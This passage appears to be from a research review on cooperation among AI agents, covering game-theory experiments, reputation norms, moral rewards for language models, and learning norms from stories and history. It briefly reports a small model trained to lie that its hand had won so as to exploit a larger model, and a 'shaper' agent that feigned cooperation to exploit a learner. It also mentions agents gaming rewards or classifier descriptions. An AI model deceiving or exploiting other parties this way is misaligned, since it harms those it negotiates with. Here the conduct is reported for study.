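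| Pair in Trust-and-Split | First agent | Second agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the sum of both payoffs, with a copy | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on the sum, with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage alignment, with a copy | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage alignment, with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage alignment, with trained on the sum | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the sum of payoffs are the best partners but also the easiest to exploit. Agents trained with advantage alignment gain somewhat less from cooperation but lose very little to a greedy opponent. They reciprocate, but they also take some advantage of agents that cooperate unconditionally, as the last row shows.

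Training an agent specifically to beat a fixed opponent is a harder test of that opponent. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with little reasoning. The small model learned to claim falsely that its hand had won, and the larger model accepted the resulting proposals. In contrast, a new learner trained against a fixed agent that had been trained with advantage alignment found no way to exploit that agent and learned to cooperate.

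The training is not yet reliable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, ended in malformed output. All the games had two players. The trainer needs to see both agents' payoffs during training, though the finished agent does not. One developer can get this data by training an agent against copies of itself, but rival companies would have to share data to train their agents together.

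An agent can also use shaping to exploit others. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small Gemma model as a "shaper". It played several episodes against a learner that updated after each one, while the shaper updated only at the end, on its total payoff. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often enough early on to keep the learner cooperating, then gradually stopped. The shaper averaged 3.96 per round and the learner 0.10, although the learner would have got at least 1 per round by always defecting.

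The same method helped both players when their interests were closer. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely settle for a hare alone. Ordinary learners settled for hares in 90% of runs and received an average payoff of 1.30, while pairs with a shaper hunted stags and averaged 3.96 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues got mutual cooperation in every run by giving the shaper a bonus for it. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs worked less well, because the shaper then cooperated while its opponent defected. The way a shaper uses its influence thus depends on its reward. The danger also depends on whether the victim keeps learning, so it would grow if companies trained their agents on records of dealings with other companies' agents.

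### Learning norms from public punishment

Reciprocity can protect both players in a two-player game. In a larger group, one agent's refusal to contribute hurts everyone, so groups often rely on shared rules about what deserves punishment. The agents that Hughes and colleagues studied could fine one another but had no shared rule about when to do it.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn such a rule. The agents can see every punishment in their group but do not share rewards or policies. Each agent has a classifier that learns from these punishments to sort behaviour into approved and disapproved. Each agent also has a built-in motive to punish whatever its group punishes. This motive addresses a second free-rider problem. The punisher gives something up while the whole group benefits, so a selfish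 agent would leave punishing to others.

The two parts reinforce each other. An agent that sees others fined for overeating classifies overeating as disapproved and starts to fine it too. Those fines give the other agents more examples to learn from. Social norms emerged in groups of these agents, and Vinitsky and colleagues investigated the conditions under which the norms helped the group.

This process doesn't check whether a norm is useful. If early punishments happen to fall on agents that clean, the classifiers will mark cleaning as disapproved and the agents will punish it. A fine of 50 deters cleaning as effectively as it deters overeating. The sellers in Anthropic's simulated market could likewise have fined anyone who cut prices. Punishment makes a norm stable, but the designer needs another way to make sure the norm is good.

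### Reputation among strangers

Tit-for-tat requires partners to meet again, which may never happen in a large population. Agents there can still cooperate if they know each other's reputations. An agent then helps a stranger partly because others will treat it better later.

The result depends on how the group assigns reputations. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 500 agents that met at random and played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each saw its own reputation and its partner's. After each round, a central judge gave the player a new reputation based on what it did and whom it did it to:

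| Norm | Cooperated with a good partner | Defected against a good partner | Cooperated with a bad partner | Defected against a bad partner | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good | cooperation |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good | cooperation |
| Image score | good | bad | good | bad | defection |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | defection |

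Of the four norms, the two that succeeded let an agent defect against a bad partner and keep its good reputation. Image score and shunning failed. Under image score, an agent's reputation depends only on whether it cooperated or defected, so an agent that punishes a defector by defecting gets a bad reputation. Under shunning, an agent that meets a bad partner gets a bad reputation whatever it does, so bad reputations spread.

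Cooperation also depended on how the agents learned. Early in training, agents that cooperate only with partners in good standing compete with agents that always defect. If enough agents become selective, the whole population quickly starts to cooperate. Stern judging requires fewer selective agents than simple standing does. Chiva Gil found that populations reached this tipping point more easily when updates contained some randomness and when the learning rate depended on how often an agent had tried each action in each situation. These results suggest that earlier researchers were more pessimistic about reputation among learning agents partly because of the algorithms they chose. The findings are preliminary and assume a judge that sees everything and never errs. Chiva Gil plans to replace this judge with agents that pass on gossip, which may be mistaken or dishonest.

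### Which mechanisms work for language models?

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of sustaining cooperation among existing language models without training them. They told each model to maximise its own points and changed the rules of the game.

The four dilemmas were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. Each player therefore wants to undercut the other, and if both reason this way, they both name $2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate, but an investor whose partner keeps everything gets nothing.

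Six models from 2024 and 2025 played: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Without any change to the rules, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it reasoned before answering. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though much less in the public goods game.

Tewolde and colleagues then tried four families of mechanism:

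- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent actions. In an extended version they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediation: players may let a mediator choose for them. Its plan is public, and might be to cooperate if everyone has delegated and otherwise defect.
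- Contracts: players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A contract can remove the dilemma. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a player that defects against a cooperator has to pay the cooperator 3. The defector then gets 2 instead of 5, and the cooperator gets 3 instead of 0. Cooperating now earns 3 whatever the other player does, and defecting earns at most 2. The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, and the players voted on which to use.

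The table shows average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if all players defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced lower-scoring ones. They could not run this simulation for reputation.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
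| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, extended | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, basic | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Theory alone would not predict these differences. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, extended reputation, mediation and contracts can each sustain full cooperation among rational players, provided there are enough future rounds for the mechanisms that depend on them. Universal defection also remains stable under each mechanism, so the proof does not establish which outcome real models will reach.

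Reputation failed largely because the models handled it badly. They were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history, which gives agents no reason to earn a good record. They defected 80–100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. Giving them more history made the results slightly worse. The weak result is therefore evidence about these models and this way of presenting a record. The rules also differed from those in Chiva Gil's simulation, where a judge labelled each agent good or bad based on its past.

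Selection favours cooperation when a mechanism is in place, because the models that cooperate well then earn the most. Without a mechanism, selection removes the few cooperators. A market in which users switch to better-scoring agents could therefore make agents more or less cooperative, depending on the rules.

High averages can hide unequal shares. Under contracts in the equal mix of models, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". As with Yang and colleagues' paying agents, a payment scheme can raise the total and still favour the players that negotiate best. Contracts also need someone to enforce the payments, and mediators need someone to carry out the announced plan. The simulation did both automatically. Repetition needs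 neither, so its score after selection is especially encouraging, but only for settings where the same partners keep meeting.

### When agents disagree about what is fair

Most of the games above have one cooperative outcome that stands out, but many real problems have several, and the parties prefer different ones. Suppose agents A and B have to agree on a schedule for a shared machine. Schedule X gives A a payoff of 8 and B a payoff of 3, schedule Y gives each of them 5, and each gets 1 if they fail to agree. An agent trained to maximise the total payoff insists on X, which totals 11 rather than 10, while one trained to avoid inequality insists on Y. If both have also learned to punish defectors, each treats the other's insistence as defection, and both end up with 1.

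In 2021, Stastny, Riché and colleagues made this objection in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They argued, and showed in experiments, that the usual methods for training cooperation fail in such bargaining problems when agents hold different norms. A developer who tests an agent only with copies of itself may easily miss the problem, since copies share a norm. Trust-and-Split does not expose it either, because giving the coins to whoever values them more yields the highest total and also gives both players equal amounts over time, as the winning hand alternates at random.

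Stastny and colleagues proposed norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. In the example, A might begin with X but accept Y once B's behaviour showed that it was consistently following an equality norm, and A would then get 5 instead of 1. In their experiments, norm-adaptive policies significantly increased cooperation.

They did not remove the problem completely, because a flexible agent can be exploited. If B knows that A will eventually accept Y, B has an incentive to hold out for it, whether or not B cares about equality. A can protect itself by accepting fewer norms, but it will then fail to agree with more of the agents it meets. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off as fundamental.

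Agents that can talk may do better if they agree on a procedure before they play. The vote in CoopEval was one such procedure. In most settings, the players unanimously approved at least one proposal 70–90% of the time. One of the two exceptions was contracts in the trust game, where the two players have different roles.

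## Moral rewards for language-model agents

Payments, punishment and reputation give an agent outside reasons to cooperate. A developer can also reward an agent for following a moral principle, such as never betraying a cooperator or raising everyone's total payoff. Researchers have turned such principles into reward formulas and used them to train language models, so far mostly in small games.

### How language models behave without moral training

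GovSim, the 2024 simulations of shared lakes and pastures, used small groups of agents. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) write a strategy for a game in plain language and then translate it into code. Half the prompts asked for a Collective strategy, which puts the group first, and half for a Selfish one. The code then played 20 rounds by itself, so large groups took little compute to run and a person could read each strategy beforehand. Players could not communicate and saw only how many had cooperated in the previous round.

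With all three models, the Collective strategies cooperated much more than the Selfish ones. But the same instruction produced different strategies across models. In a four-player public goods game, Gemini's typical Collective strategy cooperated only if all three other players had just cooperated, while Claude's and GPT's required only about one cooperating opponent. Groups in which most players used GPT's Selfish strategies earned nearly the lowest possible total.

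Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could change their agents. In each generation, every user compared payoffs with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if that user had earned more. The table shows where the population settled. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
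| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster, which takes half the group | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Larger groups weaken the incentive to contribute. In the public goods game, a contributed unit returns half a unit to the contributor in a group of four but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperative agents, and these groups can earn enough that other agents imitate them.

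The simulation leaves out communication, brand loyalty and the cost of switching agents, so Willis and colleagues treat it as a sign of risk rather than a forecast. They suggest testing whether models trained to favour good collective outcomes would change the result, though users could still gain by switching to another developer's selfish agent.

Models also differ in how often they cooperate when the prompt doesn't say whose interests to serve, so a developer who wants a particular disposition can't rely on the default. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move. It cooperated 97% of the time as first mover and 98% of the time in reply to cooperation, compared with 30% and 31% for human participants in an earlier experiment.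 Changing the payoffs made little difference. Two small OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the same game.

### Rewarding a rule or a total

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a language model directly on moral rewards in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. They used Gemma2-2b-it, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, because many agents that run on people's own devices are likely to be about that size. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the first section, except that a lone defector got 4 instead of 5. The prompt gave the payoff table and both players' last moves, and labelled the options "action1" and "action2" so that the model could not just repeat what it had learned about the prisoner's dilemma in pretraining.

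The opponent was either a fixed program playing tit-for-tat or a second language model that was learning at the same time. Four rewards gave these results against tit-for-tat:

| Reward | What the agent receives for each move | What it learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | Its own points | Defect |
| Rule-based | −3 for defecting after the opponent cooperated, otherwise 0 | Cooperate in general and almost never break the rule |
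| Utilitarian | Its own points plus the opponent's | Cooperate |
| Selfish plus rule | Its own points, minus 3 for breaking the rule | Cooperate about half the time and avoid breaking the rule |

The rule-based reward follows deontological ethics, in which the rightness of an action depends on whether it conforms to a norm. In utilitarian ethics, it depends on the action's effect on everyone's total welfare.

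The selfish reward favours defection because defecting always earns the agent 1 point more than cooperating. The utilitarian reward favours cooperation, even with an opponent that never cooperates, because cooperating always raises the two players' total by 2 points. With the combined reward, the agent does best on each move by copying the opponent's last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat. If the opponent has just cooperated, an agent that defects gains 1 point but loses 3, and if the opponent has just defected, it gains 1 point without losing any.

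The rule-based reward alone treats cooperating with a defector and defecting against one as equally good, so an agent can satisfy it by always cooperating. Agents given this reward came to favour cooperation during training, but in later tests against an opponent that moved at random, they mostly answered defection with defection. This made them harder to exploit than the utilitarian agents, which cooperated whatever the opponent did.

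The selfish agents did badly even at maximizing their own points. Steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat player earns 3 points a round, while steady defection soon earns only 1. They probably failed to learn this because the training rewarded each move separately, without crediting it for the opponent's later cooperation.

All of the agents had the same prompt, which asked for the action that would achieve the highest possible score. The morally trained agents therefore learned to put a principle ahead of the literal request. A designer of cooperative agents would want this, but a user who asked for the highest score might well object.

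### Unlearning selfishness and transferring to other games

Tennant and colleagues also tested whether moral rewards could change an agent that was already selfish. They rewarded agents for their own points for 500 episodes, then used the rule-based or utilitarian reward for another 500. Cooperation rose in the second half, though not to the level of agents trained on moral rewards for all 1,000 episodes. In later tests, the retrained agents played much like those trained on moral rewards from the start, but fell further short of both moral standards. A selfish policy can therefore be partly reversed, at least in a small model that was trained on selfish rewards only briefly.

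To test how far the training carried over, the agents played four other games in the same format, with the new labels "action3" and "action4". Agents trained on the rule followed it in all four. Agents trained on the utilitarian reward cooperated almost every time, even when this lowered the players' combined score. In one game, two defectors get 4 points each, two cooperators get 1 each, and players who choose differently get nothing. A utilitarian should defect there, but these agents still cooperated.

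They had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total. Training on the prisoner's dilemma could not teach the difference, because cooperating always raises the total in that game. Training on several games in which different actions raise the total might teach it.

Other tests suggest that the agents had partly learned to choose particular labels rather than to follow principles. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish agents kept choosing the label that had meant defection. Because that label now meant cooperation, they appeared highly moral, while the morally trained agents appeared less moral than before. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table also made the selfish agents look more cooperative than the moral ones.

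The training also affected answers to unrelated prompts. When a prompt mentioned a game but gave no payoffs, most of the agents still chose one of the two labels more than 80% of the time, in patterns similar to their play in the prisoner's dilemma. This could mean that the trained values carried over to other prompts, or only that the agents had learned to pick the first label. A prompt about flatmates deciding whether to clean, with no points involved, gives better evidence. Choices were closer to random, but the selfish agents leaned towards letting the flatmate clean and the morally trained ones towards cleaning.

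These results come from one very small model that answered with a single label, without reasoning. The untrained model rarely gave a valid answer, so Tennant and colleagues could not tell whether a moral instruction in the prompt would have worked as well as training.

### Acting as if everyone did the same

Lu and colleagues used a different moral principle, which comes from the philosopher Immanuel Kant: act only in ways that you could want everyone to act. The economists Alger and Weibull turned it into a formula in 2013, and the simplest version gives each action the value

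(1 − κ) × payoff against the actual opponent + κ × payoff if everyone acted alike.

κ (kappa) is the weight of the moral part. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating against a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 × (1 − κ) + 1 × κ = 5 − 4κ, so cooperating is better when κ is above one half. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when κ is above one third.

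An agent with a κ of 0.4 would therefore cooperate with a known defector and defect against a known cooperator, the reverse of tit-for-tat. The moral part of its reward is the same in both cases, but by cooperating it gives up 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

The problem largely disappears in the sequential game, where an agent can choose a whole strategy. If everyone cooperates when moving first, returns cooperation and punishes defection, nobody defects. The punishment therefore doesn't lower payoffs in the imagined world, and it still protects the agent from actual defectors.

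The agent considers only what it would itself receive if everyone copied it, so the formula contains no one else's payoff. This distinguishes it from the weight w on other players' gains, although both have a threshold of one third in the four-player public goods game.

Lu and colleagues used this formula to write training examples, not to calculate rewards during training. They set κ to 0.5 and generated 400 sets of payoffs for the sequential prisoner's dilemma. For each set, they computed the best strategy against opponents who cooperate as often as the human participants had, and wrote out the reasoning step by step. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to reproduce these answers, and fine-tuned a second version on 400 examples of pure self-interest.

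In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the moral agent cooperated 98% of the time as first mover, 89% after the other player cooperated and 6% after the other player defected. Only one of the six sets of payoffs led it to defect against most cooperators. In that set, mutual cooperation paid 45 each, while a lone defector got 90 and the other player got 10. The formula explains this exception, because if everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, each player would average 50 over the two roles, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation.

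Describing the desired preferences in the prompt did not work as well. GPT-4o cooperated at high rates whether the prompt described it as self-interested or moral, and the payoffs still had little effect on its choices.

### Beyond the training game

The agents followed their formulas less well in games they had not trained on. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and both get only 10 points if the other rejects it. According to Lu and colleagues, an agent following the Kantian formula would propose the unequal split and accept any offer. But their moral agent always proposed the equal split, and when offered 15 points against the proposer's 85, it accepted only 2% of the time. The self-interested agent never accepted that offer, although accepting would have earned it 15 points instead of 10.

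Lu and colleagues also estimated κ from each agent's choices across all three games, including a trust game. The estimate rose from 0.05 for the original GPT-4o to 0.41 for the moral agent, close to the target of 0.5. But the moral agent's choices implied a strong dislike of being ahead, which was not in the formula. GPT-4o had shown this dislike before fine-tuning, so the training seems to have mixed the new principle with existing tendencies.

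In dilemmas about self-driving cars, all three agents, including the original GPT-4o, judged that a car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians. The agents differed more when asked, on a scale of 0 to 100, how likely they were to buy a car that minimises deaths. The self-interested agent's answer fell from 87.5 to 20 when its fellow passenger was a family member instead of a coworker. The moral agent's answer barely changed, from 67 to 66. But the original GPT-4o was also fairly steady, at 71 and 66, so the test is stronger evidence about the effect of training for self-interest than about the effect of the moral training.

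The pricing test gave a more puzzling result. Two agents sold similar products for 300 rounds. In a single round, two sellers each maximising their own profit would charge 1.47, while a monopolist owning both would charge 1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, all the agents charged more than 1.47. GPT-4o charged the most and the moral agents the least. When the prompt encouraged undercutting, the moral agents often charged slightly less than 1.47, while the self-interested agents' prices varied around that price.

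The formula predicts that moral agents will charge more than self-interested ones. A seller that imagines its rival copying its price should move towards 1.93, where both sellers earn the most. The formula leaves out the customers' losses, so it gives the moral agents no reason to charge less. The fine-tuning may have strengthened a broader idea of moral behaviour that GPT-4o already had. The lower prices were good for the customers, but a developer could not have predicted them from the formula. Lu and colleagues ran each combination of pairing and prompt only three times.

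On standard tests, the training made GPT-4o more resistant to attempts to get around its safety rules, reduced its social bias and left its factual accuracy about the same.

### Who chooses the principle?

Developers usually train language models on people's preferences between answers. Tennant and colleagues argue that this leaves the values implicit and heavily dependent on who does the rating, whereas anyone can read an explicit reward. This is an advantage because a developer can see from the payoff table alone, before training anything, that the utilitarian reward leaves an agent open to exploitation.

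But someone still has to choose the moral theory, and reasonable theories conflict. In the game of chicken that Tennant and colleagues used, two cooperators get 2 points each, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player 1. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the utilitarian reward is higher for defecting, because the total is then 5 instead of 4, but the rule-based reward penalises defecting. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) argues more generally that several answers to a moral trade-off can be legitimate, so evaluating them requires committing to a set of principles.

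Tennant and colleagues suggest combining several moral rewards to reflect different people's values. The designer would then have to choose how much weight to give each reward. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 3 for betraying a cooperator outweighs the 1 point gained by betrayal, but a penalty of 0.5 would not.

Training on human ratings also involves choosing a moral principle. Many raters share that choice, and few of them know what principle their answers add up to. With an explicit reward, whoever writes the formula makes the choice. Explicit rewards therefore make the choice easier to see and dispute, but not more legitimate.

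Understanding the reward also doesn't guarantee that we can understand the agent trained on it. The rule given to Gemma fits in one line, but it took a test with swapped labels to show that the agents had attached moral behaviour to particular words. Strategies written as code, like those that Willis and colleagues collected, are easier to inspect because the moves come directly from the code. That works for games with two possible moves, but it would be hard to write such code for an agent that negotiates in ordinary language.

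Like the fairness rewards, the utilitarian reward requires payoffs that an agent cannot look up outside a simulation. The rule requires only a record of the other player's last move, but someone has to decide what counts as cooperation. For example, a supplier's agent that delivers late may have broken a promise or been delayed by bad weather.

### Leaving the judgement to the model

A developer could instead teach a model values through written documents and leave it to judge each situation. This is more attractive if models already reason well about moral questions. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that they can identify morally relevant facts and weigh moral considerations at least as well as human experts.

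Language models' moral judgements are not very stable, however. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 moral dilemmas with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. In each conversation, a simulated user asked whether to do something and gave one reason for it and one against. Swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the model's advice in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model.

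The models tended to favour whichever reason came last, though on average this effect was significant only when the reasons came in separate messages. Giving both reasons in one message instead of two also reversed their advice in 10–24% of cases. The models ignored irrelevant remarks, such as comments about the weather, and mostly responded sensibly to relevant new facts.

The dilemmas were designed to be close calls, so a small influence could change the answer, and clearer cases would probably produce fewer reversals. Order can also be informative, since a person who comes back with an objection may be showing that it matters to them. But the reasons and the user's final question were the same in either order. A model can weigh the considerations expertly in both conversations and still reach opposite conclusions. In a negotiation, another agent could exploit this by saving its best argument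 for last, though Tennant, Henke and colleagues tested only advice to users.

Rewarding better moral arguments doesn't necessarily fix this weakness. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model became more consistent after training with rewards for its moral arguments. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of highly ambiguous cases, down from 14.3% before training. But the model still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often (44.0%, down from 45.3%), and it accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%).

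## Learning norms from human histories and stories

Moral rewards require someone to write down a principle. A designer could instead let the agent infer how people ought to treat each other from what people have written and done. The designer then doesn't have to list every rule, and the agent can learn unstated customs. But stories, archives and recordings of behaviour contain cheating and cruelty as well as cooperation, so the designer needs a way to tell the agent which conduct to copy.

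### Turning stories into a reward

*Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (Riedl and Harrison, 2016) proposed that an AI that understands stories could learn the values a culture holds tacitly. Georgia Tech, their university, gave the example of a robot told to collect a prescription as quickly as possible. The robot might rob the pharmacy, because its instructions don't rule this out. It could learn to pay from stories about the same errand, since the customer pays in most of them.

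Their system, Quixote, turns a set of stories about one task into a reward function. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, describe the steps:

1. Software groups sentences with similar meanings into events and discards sentences that fit no group.
2. It arranges the events in a tree, in which each path from the root to a tip is one story.
3. The designer matches the events to actions that the agent can take.
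4. The agent earns a reward whenever it moves to the next event on a path, and events that occur in more of the stories earn more.
5. Reinforcement learning fills in the steps that the stories skip.

The basic reward was 10, weighted by the share of stories containing the event, so an event in half the stories would earn 5. Any action that did not advance a story received a penalty of 1. The tree also prevents one simple form of reward hacking. An agent with a fixed reward for entering a building could keep earning it by walking in and out, but with the tree it must move on to the next event to earn more.

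Harrison and colleagues tested Quixote in a small grid world with a house, a bank, a clinic, a doctor's office and a pharmacy. The agent could steal what it needed or get it honestly. The researchers wrote 213 stories themselves and matched the story events to the agent's actions by hand. After 200,000 practice episodes, the agent got a prescription, withdrew money, bought the strong drug and went home. If its medical examinations failed at both the clinic and the doctor's office, it bought the weak drug instead.

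People then watched replays of this agent and of one rewarded only for bringing either drug home. In 108 comparisons, they judged the Quixote agent more humanlike 74 times and the other agent 20 times, and called the two equal 14 times. These judgements of humanlikeness don't show which behaviour people approved of.

All the stories described acceptable ways to get medicine, so the agent earned a reward for buying it but not for stealing it. The agent had not learned that theft is wrong. If the researchers had added fifty stories about robbery, the tree would have had branches that rewarded robbery. Georgia Tech described Quixote as rewarding an agent for acting like a story's protagonist, but the reward in this test depended on which events the stories contained and how many stories contained each one.

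Stories may also lack the detail needed for behaviour as complex as driving, according to *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017). Someone describing a trip to the shops, for example, rarely mentions how they changed lanes. A later method, *Story Shaping* (2023), works better when an agent cannot follow a story exactly. The agent rewards itself for encountering the story's objects and places and for performing the story's actions. This visibly changed how agents behaved without stopping them from completing their tasks, but it still needs a story that fits the task.

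### A general sense of proper conduct

In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues wanted to learn norms that would carry over from one task to another. They used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, which gave them 1,387 sentences with ready-made labels. They replaced the names with pronouns so that a model could not simply learn that Goofus is bad, then trained classifiers on half the sentences to label conduct as proper or improper.

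The best classifier used BERT, an early language model from Google, and labelled 90.8% of the unseen comic sentences correctly, compared with 81.8% for a group of 20 people. Frazier and colleagues then tested it on plot ideas from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for writers, and on summaries of science fiction. In the table, a correlation of 0 means the labels are no better than chance and 1 means they are all correct.

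| Source of the sentences | Accuracy after training on comics | Correlation | Accuracy after more training on the new source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Goofus & Gallant* | 90.8% | 0.82 | – |
| *Plotto* | 74.1% | 0.34 | 83.8% |
| Science fiction | 65.0% | 0.38 | 87.4% |

What BERT learned from the comics did carry over to *Plotto*, but much less than its 74.1% accuracy suggests. A weaker model reached 73.7% with a correlation of only 0.06, so a classifier can score that well while barely distinguishing proper from improper conduct. The classifier also processes one sentence at a time, and "He took the bag" could describe a thief or someone helping a neighbour with the shopping.

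*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) used the classifier trained on comics to guide agents in three text-based worlds. In one, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and the shorter route is to beat an informant and shoot the robber. Doing the informant a favour and talking the robber into surrendering takes longer, so an agent rewarded only for the task is likely to learn the violent route.

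The classifier's score and the task reward were hard to balance when added together. An agent could ignore one of them, or settle on a compromise that was neither proper nor successful. Al Nahian and colleagues got better results by training the agent on the task reward and letting the classifier re-rank the possible actions at every step. Agents trained this way behaved properly and helpfully more often than agents trained on the task alone.

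Al Nahian and colleagues had 50 people write the descriptions of the actions because wording can change the classifier's output. An agent that wrote its own descriptions could get its actions approved by describing them more favorably.

### Learning from centuries of moral change

The comic strip began in 1940, but Frazier and colleagues used only strips from 1995 to 2017 because its social conventions had changed so much. Today's conventions will presumably change too. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry that AI systems will learn present values, including their blind spots, and reinforce them in users. A model trained on the preferences of slaveholders, for example, might have helped to keep slavery respectable. The researchers want models to learn how moral views change, so that AI doesn't hold that change back.

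Qiu and colleagues used 38 gigabytes of books, newspapers, laws and other texts from 1221 to 2022. For each of nine centuries, they trained two sizes of Llama 3, a Meta language model, on that century's texts. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of the past. To measure how close two models' values are, they asked each model 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews and condensed its answers into 19 scores.

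An AI agent then moves through the centuries one at a time, learning from each stand-in's preferences. Qiu and colleagues set three tasks:

- Follow: the agent has to match the values of the current century.
- Predict: the agent scores more for being close to the values of later centuries.
- Coevolve: the stand-in also learns from the agent, and the score depends on how close the stand-in comes to the values of later centuries.

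The simplest method trains the agent on each century's preferences as they arrive. The alternative forecasts future preferences from past trends and trains the agent towards the forecast. For example, if support for a practice rose from 20% to 40% over one century, a straight-line forecast for the next would be 60%. Qiu and colleagues tried each method with two common training techniques. RLHF trains a separate model to predict people's preferences and uses its output as a reward, while DPO trains directly on the preferences. Where they ran two variants, the table gives the better result. Higher numbers are better.

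| Method | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO | Coevolve, RLHF | Coevolve, DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current preferences | 4.3 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 | 38.6 | 36.7 |
| Forecast one century ahead | 6.2 | 6.9 | 27.2 | 31.3 | failed | 36.5 |
| Forecast two centuries ahead | 6.8 | 6.7 | 29.5 | 30.1 | failed | 39.0 |

With DPO, training on current preferences beat forecasting even on the prediction task. With RLHF, forecasting helped on the first two tasks but broke the model's ability to follow instructions on the third. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and the results don't yet show that a model can learn the direction of moral change from history.

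Qiu and colleagues found that the stand-ins reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. This may be partly because each started as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text. Almost all the historical documents are in English, so the models learn from a narrow part of the world's moral history.

### Learning norms by watching people interact

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded people's conduct as it happened, rather than relying on later descriptions in books and stories. They had 96 people play a game in which one player controls a pedestrian, the other controls a vehicle, and both want to cross the same spot first. Each player starts with 50 points and loses points by changing speed. The first to cross gets another 50. If they collide, the vehicle's player ends with −100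 and the pedestrian's with −150. For both to do well, one has to give up the bonus, and they have only a few seconds to settle which one.

The researchers sorted 3,456 of these encounters by the players' combined score and compared the good ones with the bad. Three things distinguished them:

- Predictability: in the best encounters, it was soon clear who would go first.
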